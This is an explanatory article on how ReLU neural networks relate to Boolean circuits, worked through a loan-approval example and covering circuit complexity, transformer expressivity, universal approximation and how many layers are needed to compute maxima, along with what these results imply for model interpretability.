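# Neural networks as continuous generalisations of Boolean circuits: expressive power and the difficulty of interpreting them

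## What are Boolean circuits, neural networks, linear models and decision trees?

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, simple components that each take one or two yes/no signals and produce another. Engineers use such circuits to describe computer chips, and theorists use them to measure how hard a function is to compute. A neural network also consists of simple connected components, but they work with ordinary numbers, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit a set of examples. With suitable connection strengths, a neural network can do anything a Boolean circuit can. It can also respond to quantities that a circuit cannot take in directly, such as an income slightly higher than last year's.

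Many people find trained neural networks hard to understand and recommend linear models or decision trees instead. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, and a decision tree tests one input at a time. Comparing how all four kinds of model do the same small task helps us judge whether linear models and decision trees are easier to understand, and whether neural networks' similarity to Boolean circuits helps explain the difference.

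### One loan rule, four models

Suppose a bank records whether each loan applicant has a steady income (x₁), has repaid earlier debts (x₂) and has a guarantor (x₃), using 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bank lends to anyone with at least two of the three. This is a Boolean function, a rule that maps a fixed number of bits to one bit. Its truth table lists the answer for every combination of the three bits.

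| Steady income (x₁) | Debts repaid (x₂) | Guarantor (x₃) | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table is complete, but each additional fact doubles its length. The four models are different ways to describe the function without listing every row.

**Boolean circuit.** An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The loan rule becomes (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂)). This circuit has size 4 because it uses four gates. Its depth, the longest path from an input to the output, is 3, because a signal from x₁ can pass through the inner OR, then an AND, then the final OR. A more obvious circuit for the same function uses five gates, with one AND for each pair of facts and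 two ORs to join them. A circuit has no loops, but one gate may feed several others, so the circuit can reuse an intermediate result.

A **linear model** multiplies each input by a number, its weight, and compares the sum with a threshold. Here every weight is 1 and the threshold is 2, so the bank approves if the three facts add up to at least 2. A bank that cared more about income could raise the weight on x₁.

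**Decision tree.** The tree tests income first, then the repayment record. An applicant with a steady income is approved if the record is good, and otherwise the decision depends on the guarantor. An applicant without a steady income is rejected if the record is bad, and otherwise the decision again depends on the guarantor. The tree has five tests and six leaves (the end points that hold the answers), but each applicant goes through at most three tests.

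**Neural network.** A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. In the networks at issue here that function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. For the loan rule, let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and use a layer of two neurons:

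h₁ = max(0, s − 1) and h₂ = max(0, s − 2).

The output is h₁ − h₂. When s is 0 or 1, both neurons give 0. When s is 2, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, and when s is 3, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 1 in both cases. The bank approves when the output is at least ½. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines networks the same way, with ReLU layers and a yes/no step at the end. Under this definition, a linear model is a network with no layers between input and output.

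The value of s doesn't have to be a whole number. If a bank scored each fact anywhere between 0 and 1, the network's output would be 0 until s reached 1, rise in a straight line to 1 at s = 2, and stay at 1 after that. A continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, like this one, is called piecewise linear. Before the final yes/no step, a ReLU network always computes a piecewise linear function, because weighted sums and ReLUs can add bends to a graph but can't make it curved or discontinuous.

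The extra layer lets the network approve people with exactly two of the three facts if its output is changed to h₁ − 2h₂. A circuit or a tree can also compute this rule, but no linear model can. A linear model would have to approve applicants (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) and reject (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Whatever the weights, the scores in each pair add up to 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃. But both approved scores must reach the threshold and both rejected scores must fall below it, which is impossible if the totals are equal.

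### Neurons as logic

The comparison between neurons and logic dates from McCulloch and Pitts (1943). In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, they treated a neuron as a device that either fires or does not, so its firing can stand for a proposition that is either true or false. The neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once, unless an inhibitory input is also active. For nets without loops, they proved that logical expressions with time delays can describe the behaviour of every net, and that for every expression of the right form there is a net that behaves accordingly. As an illustration, they designed a net for an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin only for a moment feels hot.

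Without loops, these nets cannot compute every logical function, though later accounts sometimes say they can. One of the theorems rules out any expression that is true when all its parts are false, so a loop-free net of this type cannot fire when none of its inputs fire, and it cannot compute a plain NOT. Modern neurons avoid this problem with a bias, which lets them produce a nonzero output when every input is 0.

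Two remarks in McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper bear on interpretability. The first is that indefinitely many nets, all wired differently, can realise any given expression, so knowing what a net computes does not tell us how it computes it. Second, when they replaced a net that learns with an equivalent one whose connections never change, they added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". The same caution applies to any proof that a modern network is equivalent to some circuit.

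### Polynomial, exponential, P and NP

Three facts give eight possible applicants, few enough for anyone to check them all. For larger models, the feasibility of checking every case depends on how fast the work grows with the number of inputs, n. Growth is polynomial if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if each extra input multiplies the work, as in 2ⁿ. At n = 10, n³ and 2ⁿ are nearly equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. At n = 60, n³ is 216,000, and a computer that checks a billion cases a second would check that many in a fraction of a millisecond. The same computer would need about 36 years to check 2⁶⁰ cases and about 40 trillion years to check 2¹⁰⁰.

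Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, builds its main categories on this contrast. P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in a polynomial number of steps. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in a polynomial number of steps, even if the evidence is hard to find. For example, the question of whether a large loan circuit would approve any applicant is in NP. If someone names an applicant it would approve, running the circuit confirms the answer. Without such a hint, the obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ applicants, and no known method always avoids exponential work.

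In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example, that of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. This problem, the circuit problem and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, which means they are the hardest problems in NP and a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all.

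Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but this was still unproved when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. A proof would have to show, among much else, that no choice of weights lets a neural network of manageable size solve the friendship problem. The algebraic version of the question concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. It was settled in November 2026, when Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that one formula, the permanent of a matrix, needs more of these operations than any polynomial allows. The result, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, leaves the Boolean question open.

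These categories are a rough guide to which problems computers can solve in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that an algorithm taking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps counts as polynomial, although nobody could run it. Conversely, many NP-complete problems have large families of cases that computers solve quickly. NP-completeness describes a problem's worst cases, and a particular bank's circuit may be a much easier case.

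### Two meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a model interpretable often mean that a person can follow the whole of it. The strict version, which Lipton (2016) named simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, requires that a human given the inputs and weights could work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by this term and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Simulatability depends on a model's size as much as its type. A person could easily work through all four versions of the loan rule, but not a linear model with ten thousand inputs. Lipton argued that a very deep tree or a very wide linear model could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short list of weights can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination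 to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or a weak immune system.

The other meaning concerns whether anyone can get reliable answers to particular questions about a model, such as which smallest change would have got an applicant the loan. Barceló and colleagues consider one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions take less computation to answer, whether a person or a machine does the computing. They do not present this as the one right definition, and it leaves out the human reader, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it.

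The two can come apart. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a lender's rule that turns down anyone who has both a short credit history and a bad trade on record, or who fits any of several similar combinations. Such a rule is a Boolean circuit of depth 2, provided its gates may take any number of inputs. It could have hundreds of combinations and run to several pages, too long for anyone to hold in mind. Yet a rejected customer needs to see only one combination that applies, and that one is a complete and correct reason for the denial. (An approved customer who wanted to know why would be worse off, since the answer has to show that every combination fails.)

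Experiments on people also suggest that ease of understanding depends on the task. In a user study, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) compared decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a probability. Participants had to work out a model's output and how that output would change if an input changed. They did best with trees on both tasks. They did better with logistic regression than with neural networks on the second task, but there was no evidence that they did so on the first, at least with the way the researchers displayed the models. The study therefore only partly supports the common belief that linear models are easier to read than neural networks.

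A model can also be unreadable because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin uses "black box" both for these models and for models that are too complicated to understand. If a complicated model is public, outsiders at least know which inputs it uses and can examine how it works. If a model is secret, they may be unable even to submit test cases, however simple it is inside. Rudin believes that COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is simple but secret. A very simple model is easy to reconstruct from its outputs, so a company that wants to keep its model secret has a motive to complicate it. Circuits are relevant only to the difficulty that comes from complexity, since secrecy is a matter for contracts and law.

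The word "circuit" also has a different meaning in research on how trained networks work, where it refers to a part of a network that seems to carry out one task, such as detecting curves in an image. The neurons in such a mechanistic circuit pass real numbers to one another and need not behave like AND or OR gates. Finding one is therefore not evidence that the network works internally as a Boolean circuit.

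Boolean circuits can be hard to understand in a precise sense, because deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. Neural networks can compute whatever circuits compute, which raises the question of whether they are also as hard to understand. Whether a type of model can express a function at all is a separate question from whether it can do so at a manageable size, and neither answer determines what training actually produces.

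## How can a ReLU network imitate a Boolean circuit, and a circuit a network?

A ReLU network can imitate a circuit because single neurons can do the work of gates. As long as every input is 0 or 1, one neuron is enough for NOT and one for AND:

NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The sum inside the AND neuron is 1 when both inputs are 1. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, and the ReLU outputs 0. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) gives these formulas and extends AND to k inputs by subtracting k − 1 instead of 1.

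OR takes more work, because no single ReLU outputs 0 for (0, 0) and exactly 1 for the other three pairs. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) adds the weight on y to the sum, and the output has to stay at 1, so that weight must be 0. By the same argument the weight on x must be 0 too, and then the output is the same for every input. Bates therefore builds OR from NOR, which is 1 when neither input is 1:

x NOR y = ReLU(1 − x − y)

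x OR y = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y))

The outer neuron only subtracts from 1. If another gate follows, its weights and bias can do that subtraction, so OR needs only one neuron, like the other gates.

### From gates to whole circuits

The loan circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂)) has four gates, and four neurons can replace them one for one:

n = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if the applicant has neither a steady income nor a good repayment record

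a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if the applicant has both

b = ReLU(x₃ − n), which is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and at least one of the other two

m = ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if both a and b are 0

The output is 1 − m. For an applicant with an income and a guarantor but a bad record, n = 0, a = 0, b = 1 and m = 0, so the output is 1 and the bank approves.

Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) prove a general version of this in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*. They list small ReLU networks for many gates, including AND, OR and NOT, as well as addition, multiplication and maximum for numbers of limited precision. Replacing each gate with its network gives a ReLU network with the same overall wiring as the circuit. If no gate has more than, say, two inputs, the size of each replacement has a fixed limit, so the network's size is proportional to the circuit's.

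The network may need extra neurons if it must consist of strict layers, where each neuron receives signals only from the layer just before. In the loan network, a is computed one layer before b, so it must be carried forward a layer. A neuron with weight 1 and no bias can do this, since the ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged. In a deep circuit, these extra neurons can multiply the total number of neurons by up to the circuit's depth. Connections that skip layers make them unnecessary.

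The translation doesn't always give the smallest network. The loan rule needed only two neurons when the network counted the facts with ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2). The same two neurons compute "at least two of the facts hold" for any number of facts.

Most rules have no such shortcut. With B yes/no facts there are 2^(2^B) possible rules, which is 256 for three facts and more than 10³⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ for twenty. Kratsios and colleagues use a known theorem that every rule has a circuit of roughly 2^B/B gates when B is large. They allow up to 5B weights to replace each gate, so a network with about 5 × 2^B nonzero weights can compute any rule. Ignoring a correction factor that shrinks towards 1 as B grows, that is about 5 million weights for 20 facts and nearly 6 billion billion for 60.

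This is little better than storing the truth table. Mukherjee and Basu (2017) point out in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* that a network can store the table directly, using a single layer with one neuron per row. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) is 1 for the applicant (1, 1, 0) and 0 for everyone else, and the loan rule is the sum of four such neurons, one for each row that ends in approval. A network can therefore compute any Boolean function, but for most functions it would have to be impractically large, because there are far fewer small circuits than Boolean functions.

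### XOR, and the space between the corners

XOR, "exactly one of the two", is the standard example of a function that no linear model can compute. (The earlier rule of exactly two facts out of three becomes XOR for applicants with a steady income.) Two ReLUs and a weighted sum are enough:

x XOR y = ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1)

| x | y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
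| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A circuit is defined only for the four inputs in this table, while the network also has an output for every other pair of numbers. At (0.5, 0) the output is 0.5, and at (0.5, 0.5) it is 1, because the inputs sum to 1 and the second neuron is still at 0. Plotted over the square whose corners are the four Boolean inputs, the output forms a ridge of height 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and slopes down to 0 at the other two corners. The network is continuous in the sense that a small change in the input never makes the output jump.

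The truth table doesn't force this particular shape. Consider another network with two neurons:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

This computes the distance between x and y. Its values at the corners are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so as a Boolean function it is also XOR. It agrees with the first network along the edges of the square, but at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), its output is 0 where the first network's is 1. Any weighted average of the two networks agrees with both at the corners, and its value at the centre can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the weights. So infinitely many ReLU networks compute XOR, and the truth table does not determine which of them is right for inputs between 0 and 1.

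Probability offers one way to extend XOR to inputs between 0 and 1. If x and y are the probabilities that two independent facts hold, the probability that exactly one holds is x + y − 2xy, which is 0.5 at the centre of the unit square. No ReLU network matches this formula exactly over the whole square, because the formula's graph is curved and a ReLU network's graph is made of flat pieces.

ReLU gates that are correct on 0 and 1 can also give misleading outputs on values nearby. An AND neuron with both inputs at 0.9 outputs 0.8. Combining two such outputs with another AND gives 0.6, and the next two levels give 0.2 and 0. The error doubles at each level until the output reaches 0, so sixteen conditions that are each nine-tenths true come out as completely false. Gates in a computer chip avoid this because each one restores its signal to 0 or 1, whereas ReLU gates pass errors on.

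### Why slopes allow training

Networks use ReLUs despite this drawback because of how they are trained. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how the error on the training examples would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For this to work, a slight change in a weight must affect the output.

A hard gate usually gives gradient descent no information about which way to change the weights. Benson (2026), in *Embedding boolean circuits in a neural network*, writes AND as a neuron that outputs 1 if x + y − 1.5 is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose training has not finished and the two weights are 0.7 instead of 1. For the input (1, 1) the total is −0.1, so the gate wrongly outputs 0. Raising one weight by 0.01 changes the total to −0.09, but the output is still 0 and the error does not change.

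A ReLU neuron with the same two weights and a bias of −1 outputs 0.4 for (1, 1). The same small increase in a weight moves the output to 0.41, closer to the correct value of 1. If the error is the squared difference from 1, a single gradient step of size 0.1 raises both weights to 0.82 and the bias to −0.88. The output is then 0.76, and the error has fallen from 0.36 to about 0.06.

Slopes make training possible but don't guarantee that it works, because a ReLU can also get stuck. If both weights had started at 0.4, the total would have been negative for all four inputs. The output and its slope would both have been 0, so training would never have changed the weights.

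In *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, Pan and Srikumar (2016) generated 10,000 labelled examples from each of six random ReLU networks with 3 or 10 hidden neurons (neurons between input and output), then trained new networks to reproduce the labels. New ReLU networks of the original size always reached low error. Networks with the same number of nearly hard gates failed, as expected, because they were too small to express the answer. Networks with 2ⁿ nearly hard gates in place of n ReLUs were large enough to express it exactly. These did better with n = 10, but with n = 3 their error was still rather large, so training had failed to find a solution that existed. The comparison favours ReLUs, because ReLU networks produced the labels. Pan and Srikumar suggest that the failures come from the shape of the error surface and from the wider range of functions that hard gates can express. Another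 likely cause, which the experiment did not test separately, is that the gates' slopes are almost flat.

### A network as a circuit of bits

A Boolean circuit can also imitate a ReLU network, because a computer stores each weight and signal as a fixed number of bits, and adds and multiplies them with logic gates. To add two bits, XOR gives the sum digit and AND gives the carry. Five gates can add two bits and an incoming carry, and a chain of these adders handles longer numbers. The ReLU needs few gates, because one bit of each number shows whether it is negative, and if it is, the gates set the number to 0.

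Writing out every operation in this way turns the whole network into a Boolean circuit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the method taught in school takes about 1,400 gates, so a network that does a million multiplications becomes a circuit with well over a billion gates. Building the known weights into the wiring reduces that number. The circuit's size grows only in proportion to the number of operations times a modest power of the number of bits. The circuit reproduces exactly what the computer calculates when it runs the network, including rounding errors. Running the same weights with 8-bit numbers gives a different circuit, which may lead to different decisions.

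A more compact translation uses threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set threshold, as in the linear model of the loan rule. If both weights are 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. Mukherjee and Basu show that two ReLUs can copy any threshold gate on Boolean inputs. If the weights are whole numbers, the formula is ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t), where s is the weighted sum and t is the threshold. Setting t = 2 gives the loan network again.

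In the opposite direction, Mukherjee and Basu cite a classic theorem by Wolfgang Maass about a broad family of neural networks, including ReLU networks, that take Boolean inputs and give a yes/no answer. A circuit made only of threshold gates can compute the same function as any such network, with at most a constant-factor increase in depth and a polynomial increase in the number of gates.

### Why real-valued inputs can cost exponentially more

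Pan and Srikumar have a theorem that at first seems to contradict this. It concerns networks with one hidden layer of n ReLUs and a yes/no output, where all the output weights have the same sign. For every n above 1, reproducing some of these networks requires 2ⁿ − 1 threshold units. That is 1,023 threshold units for ten ReLUs and more than a million for twenty.

A case with two ReLUs shows where the number comes from. Suppose the network outputs yes when ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is at least 1. Each ReLU equals the larger of its input and 0, so the sum equals the largest of 0, x, y and x + y. The output is yes exactly when x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 or x + y ≥ 1. Each condition is one threshold unit, and the border between yes and no has three straight parts. With n ReLUs, there is one condition for each non-empty subset of them, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 in total.

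The two results don't contradict each other, because Pan and Srikumar allow any real number as an input, while Maass's theorem concerns bits. On real inputs, a threshold network has to reproduce the border exactly, and each straight part of the border needs its own unit. Adding layers doesn't help, since units in later layers receive only 0s and 1s from earlier ones and can't add a line in a new direction. On Boolean inputs, the network only has to be right at the corners of the Boolean cube. Pan and Srikumar cite a result by Martens and colleagues that the number of threshold units needed is then at most quadratic in the size of the ReLU network.

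Despite the theorem, networks on real computers can be translated into circuits without exponential growth. If x and y are 16-bit numbers, the gates can work on the separate bits, and a circuit can compute each ReLU, add the results and compare the total with 1. The translation needs exponentially many gates only when each gate has to treat a number as a single quantity. ReLUs also do not always reduce the number of units needed. Pan and Srikumar show that for some networks with n threshold units, an equivalent ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least n neurons.

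### TC⁰ and transformers

Maass's theorem is one reason theorists often study neural networks as threshold circuits. They usually use the class TC⁰, which contains the yes/no problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially as the input gets longer. Such circuits can sort, multiply and divide numbers. Constant depth corresponds to a network with the same number of layers for every input length.

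Fortnow (2025), in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits*, calls TC⁰ "a rough theoretical model for neural nets". The definition of TC⁰ allows a completely different circuit for each input length, even if no algorithm could find it. Complexity theorists used to regard this freedom, called nonuniformity, as a technicality. Fortnow argues that trained weights are an example of it, because a long and expensive training process fixes them in advance. Readers of the post objected that each new generation of models has more layers, so the depth isn't constant, and that a trained model is one fixed object, not a separate circuit for each length. Fortnow conceded that statements about unlimited growth are hard to apply to real machines, and noted that a "shallow" network now means one with hundreds of layers.

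Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, fit the model under certain conditions. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and in each layer a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarises how the results depend on the form of attention. If each position can draw on only one other position, the transformer falls into AC⁰, a weaker class with AND, OR and NOT gates but no general threshold gates. If attention can average over several positions, the transformer can do more, but TC⁰-type bounds still apply.

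A network's power also depends on the precision of its numbers. Researchers commonly assume that the number of bits in each signal grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which gives about 20 bits for a million tokens. That is enough to record a position in the text but far too little to record the text itself. Without some limit, a single neuron could hold an unlimited memory. Bates implements a construction from the 1990s by Siegelmann and Sontag that does this in a network with loops. It stores a stack of bits as one base-4 fraction, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The stack 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16, or 0.8125. Each further bit needs two more binary digits, so a real computer soon runs out of precision.

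A transformer can also get around the limit on depth by writing out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so a longer text allows a longer chain of calculations that depend on one another. Bates demonstrates the mechanism with a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One pass through the network performs one step of the machine. To check that the brackets in "()" match, it takes nine passes. (A TC⁰ circuit can check brackets without writing anything down, so this example shows how the method works, not that it was needed.)

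The gain in power can be large. Bates summarises a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of steps can solve every problem in P. Li and Wang proved that a transformer with a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits, can do whatever a Turing machine can, if it has enough room to write. For each step of the machine, their transformer may write as many tokens as the machine has memory cells in use. The transformer that Bates implements writes only one token per step, but the machine's running time must be known in advance because the transformer's internal signals get longer as that time increases.

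Nobody has proved that written steps add anything, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Fortnow noted in October 2025 that nobody could even rule out that nonuniform TC⁰ contains NEXP, a vastly larger class than NP. The wave of AI-generated proofs since then does not seem to have changed this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title that mentions a limit on TC⁰. Aaronson's blog post of 25 November on the latest breakthroughs in complexity theory, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), doesn't mention one either. Almost all theorists would still be astonished if TC⁰ turned out to contain P.

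### Is a network a "continuous generalisation" of a circuit?

The phrase "continuous generalisations of Boolean circuits" is accurate about the gates. For every Boolean circuit, there is a ReLU network of proportional size that gives the same output on every Boolean input, also gives an output for all the values in between, and has slopes that gradient descent can use.

The phrase "continuous generalisation" is misleading if it suggests that a circuit has one natural continuous version. The two XOR networks give opposite answers at the centre of the square, and the truth table doesn't determine which is better. If a lender's data include incomes and account balances as well as yes/no facts, many decisions depend on network behaviour that the corresponding Boolean rule doesn't specify.

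Calling networks a generalisation of circuits also suggests that they can compute more than circuits can. This is true of idealised networks that work with exact real numbers. But a network on an actual computer is itself a large Boolean circuit, so it can't compute anything that no circuit could, and something else must make it harder to understand than a decision tree.

A network can compute a Boolean function without containing anything like a gate. In the first XOR network, ReLU(x + y) counts how many inputs are 1, so it outputs 2 when both are, and 2 is not a truth value. Bates observes that every weight in the compiled networks has a known purpose, but attributes this to how the networks were constructed, not to analysis of the finished networks. Someone given only the weights would have to work out the purpose of each one, and weights that came from training may not each have a purpose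 to recover.

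## Is universal approximation the reason networks are hard to interpret?

Universal approximation doesn't by itself explain why networks are hard to interpret, because decision trees have this property too and people find them comparatively easy to read. Mathematicians have proved that a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. People often blame this flexibility for the difficulty, since knowing that a model is a network gives no clue to what that particular network is doing.

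### What the theorem guarantees

Cybenko, Funahashi, and Hornik and colleagues published early versions of the universal approximation theorem in 1989, each with different conditions on the activation function, the fixed function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) replaced most of these conditions with the single requirement that the activation function not be a polynomial.

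Take any continuous function f of n real inputs, any bounded region of inputs (including its edges) and any tolerance ε above zero. Then some network with one hidden layer has an output

β₁σ(w₁·x − θ₁) + … + βₖσ(wₖ·x − θₖ)

that differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. Here σ is the activation function, each w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the number of neurons, k, can be as large as necessary. Apart from mild conditions on how badly σ may jump, the theorem holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

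ReLU qualifies because its graph has a corner, which no polynomial has. Squaring does not qualify, because if every neuron squares its weighted sum, the output is a quadratic function of the inputs, however many neurons there are. The bias (θ in the formula) matters too. Leshno and colleagues give the example of neurons that compute sin(wx) with no bias. Sums of these always change sign when x does, so they cannot approximate cos(x).

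### Building a function from bumps

With a single input, three ReLUs make a triangular bump of height 1 centred at c:

[ReLU(x − c + h) − 2 × ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − h)] / h

The output is 0 up to c − h, rises in a straight line to 1 at c, falls back to 0 at c + h and stays there. A sum of these bumps can approximate a function if their centres are h apart and each bump is multiplied by the function's value at its centre. The sum matches the function at every centre and is a straight line between neighbouring centres.

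For x² between 0 and 1, a spacing of ¼ keeps the error to at most 1/64, and a spacing of 1/100 keeps it to at most 1/40,000. Neighbouring bumps bend at the same points, so they can share neurons. With a spacing of ¼, four neurons are enough:

¼ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(x − ¼) + ½ReLU(x − ½) + ½ReLU(x − ¾)

Every piecewise linear function of one variable is a sum of hinges like these, plus a constant. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also gives a construction only two neurons wide that computes any such function exactly on an interval where the function is never negative. The network gets deeper with each additional bend.

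A function of several inputs can be approximated by adding up functions that each depend on only one weighted sum of the inputs. For example, xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², and bumps can approximate each square. The same method works for the probability formula x + y − 2xy, which no ReLU network can match exactly. About forty neurons in one hidden layer keep the error below 0.002 over the unit square. Sums of this kind can approximate every continuous function, and Leshno and colleagues use this fact to reduce the general theorem to the case of one input.

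### What the theorem leaves out

The universal approximation theorem sets no limit on the size of the network. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) notes that the number of hidden neurons required can be arbitrarily large, and no single width is enough for every target. Therefore, no network that someone builds can approximate every target. For example, a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible settings, far fewer than the 2^1,048,576 possible rules for deriving a yes/no answer from twenty yes/no facts.

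The theorem also doesn't cover training. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning". They prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen region. At x = 10, the four-neuron network for x² outputs 16.75 instead of 100, because its last straight piece continues beyond x = 1. Adding more straight pieces between 0 and 1 hardly helps, since the output at 10 then approaches 19. A lender's model trained on ordinary incomes could make the same kind of error on a very rich applicant.

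### Exact representation, and how much depth it takes

Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that ReLU networks can compute any continuous piecewise linear function exactly. ReLU networks compute only functions of this kind, so the class of functions they can compute is the class of continuous piecewise linear functions.

The proof depends on the maximum function. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 linear expressions. The loan network, max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2), is already in this form. A network for any function in this class can therefore be built from parallel copies of a network that finds the maximum of n + 1 numbers.

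Finding the larger of two numbers takes one hidden layer, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). For more numbers, Arora and colleagues arranged these comparisons like a knockout tournament, so four numbers take two hidden layers, eight take three and a thousand take ten. Any piecewise linear function of n inputs needs at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A single hidden layer is not always enough. The graph of max(0, x, y) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. A neuron in the first hidden layer bends the output along a whole straight line, and adding more neurons to that layer can't make the bend stop at the origin. Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017 that the maximum of three numbers needs a second hidden layer.

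Hertrich, Basu and colleagues conjectured that no network could use fewer layers than the tournament, so the number of layers needed would keep growing with the number of inputs. Later work confirmed this for networks whose weights are all whole numbers. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) disproved the general conjecture by finding the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. The formula adds five expressions, subtracts four others and halves the result. If x₁ is the largest input, one of the expressions equals 2x₁ and the other eight cancel in pairs. The formula reduced the number of layers needed for n inputs to ⌈log₃(n − 1)⌉ + 1.

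Computer searches soon went further. In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, Rueß and colleagues (2026) showed that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of twelve numbers. They conjectured that two are always enough, but thought current techniques could not prove it. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, August 2026) still called it "completely open" whether any constant number of layers is enough, however many numbers there are.

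In October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, proved the conjecture. Every ReLU network, however deep, has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. The proof translates the problem into geometry, where the maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). Two hidden layers can produce pyramids whose bases are slanted boxes. Adding and subtracting these pyramids gives the simplex, apart from lower-dimensional pieces that the same argument handles in turn. The paper contains two proofs, both developed with substantial help from AI models, and one has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean. Two other groups found proofs at about the same time.

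### What two layers cost

*A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a modestly sized network that computes the maximum of six numbers, with 17 neurons in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second.

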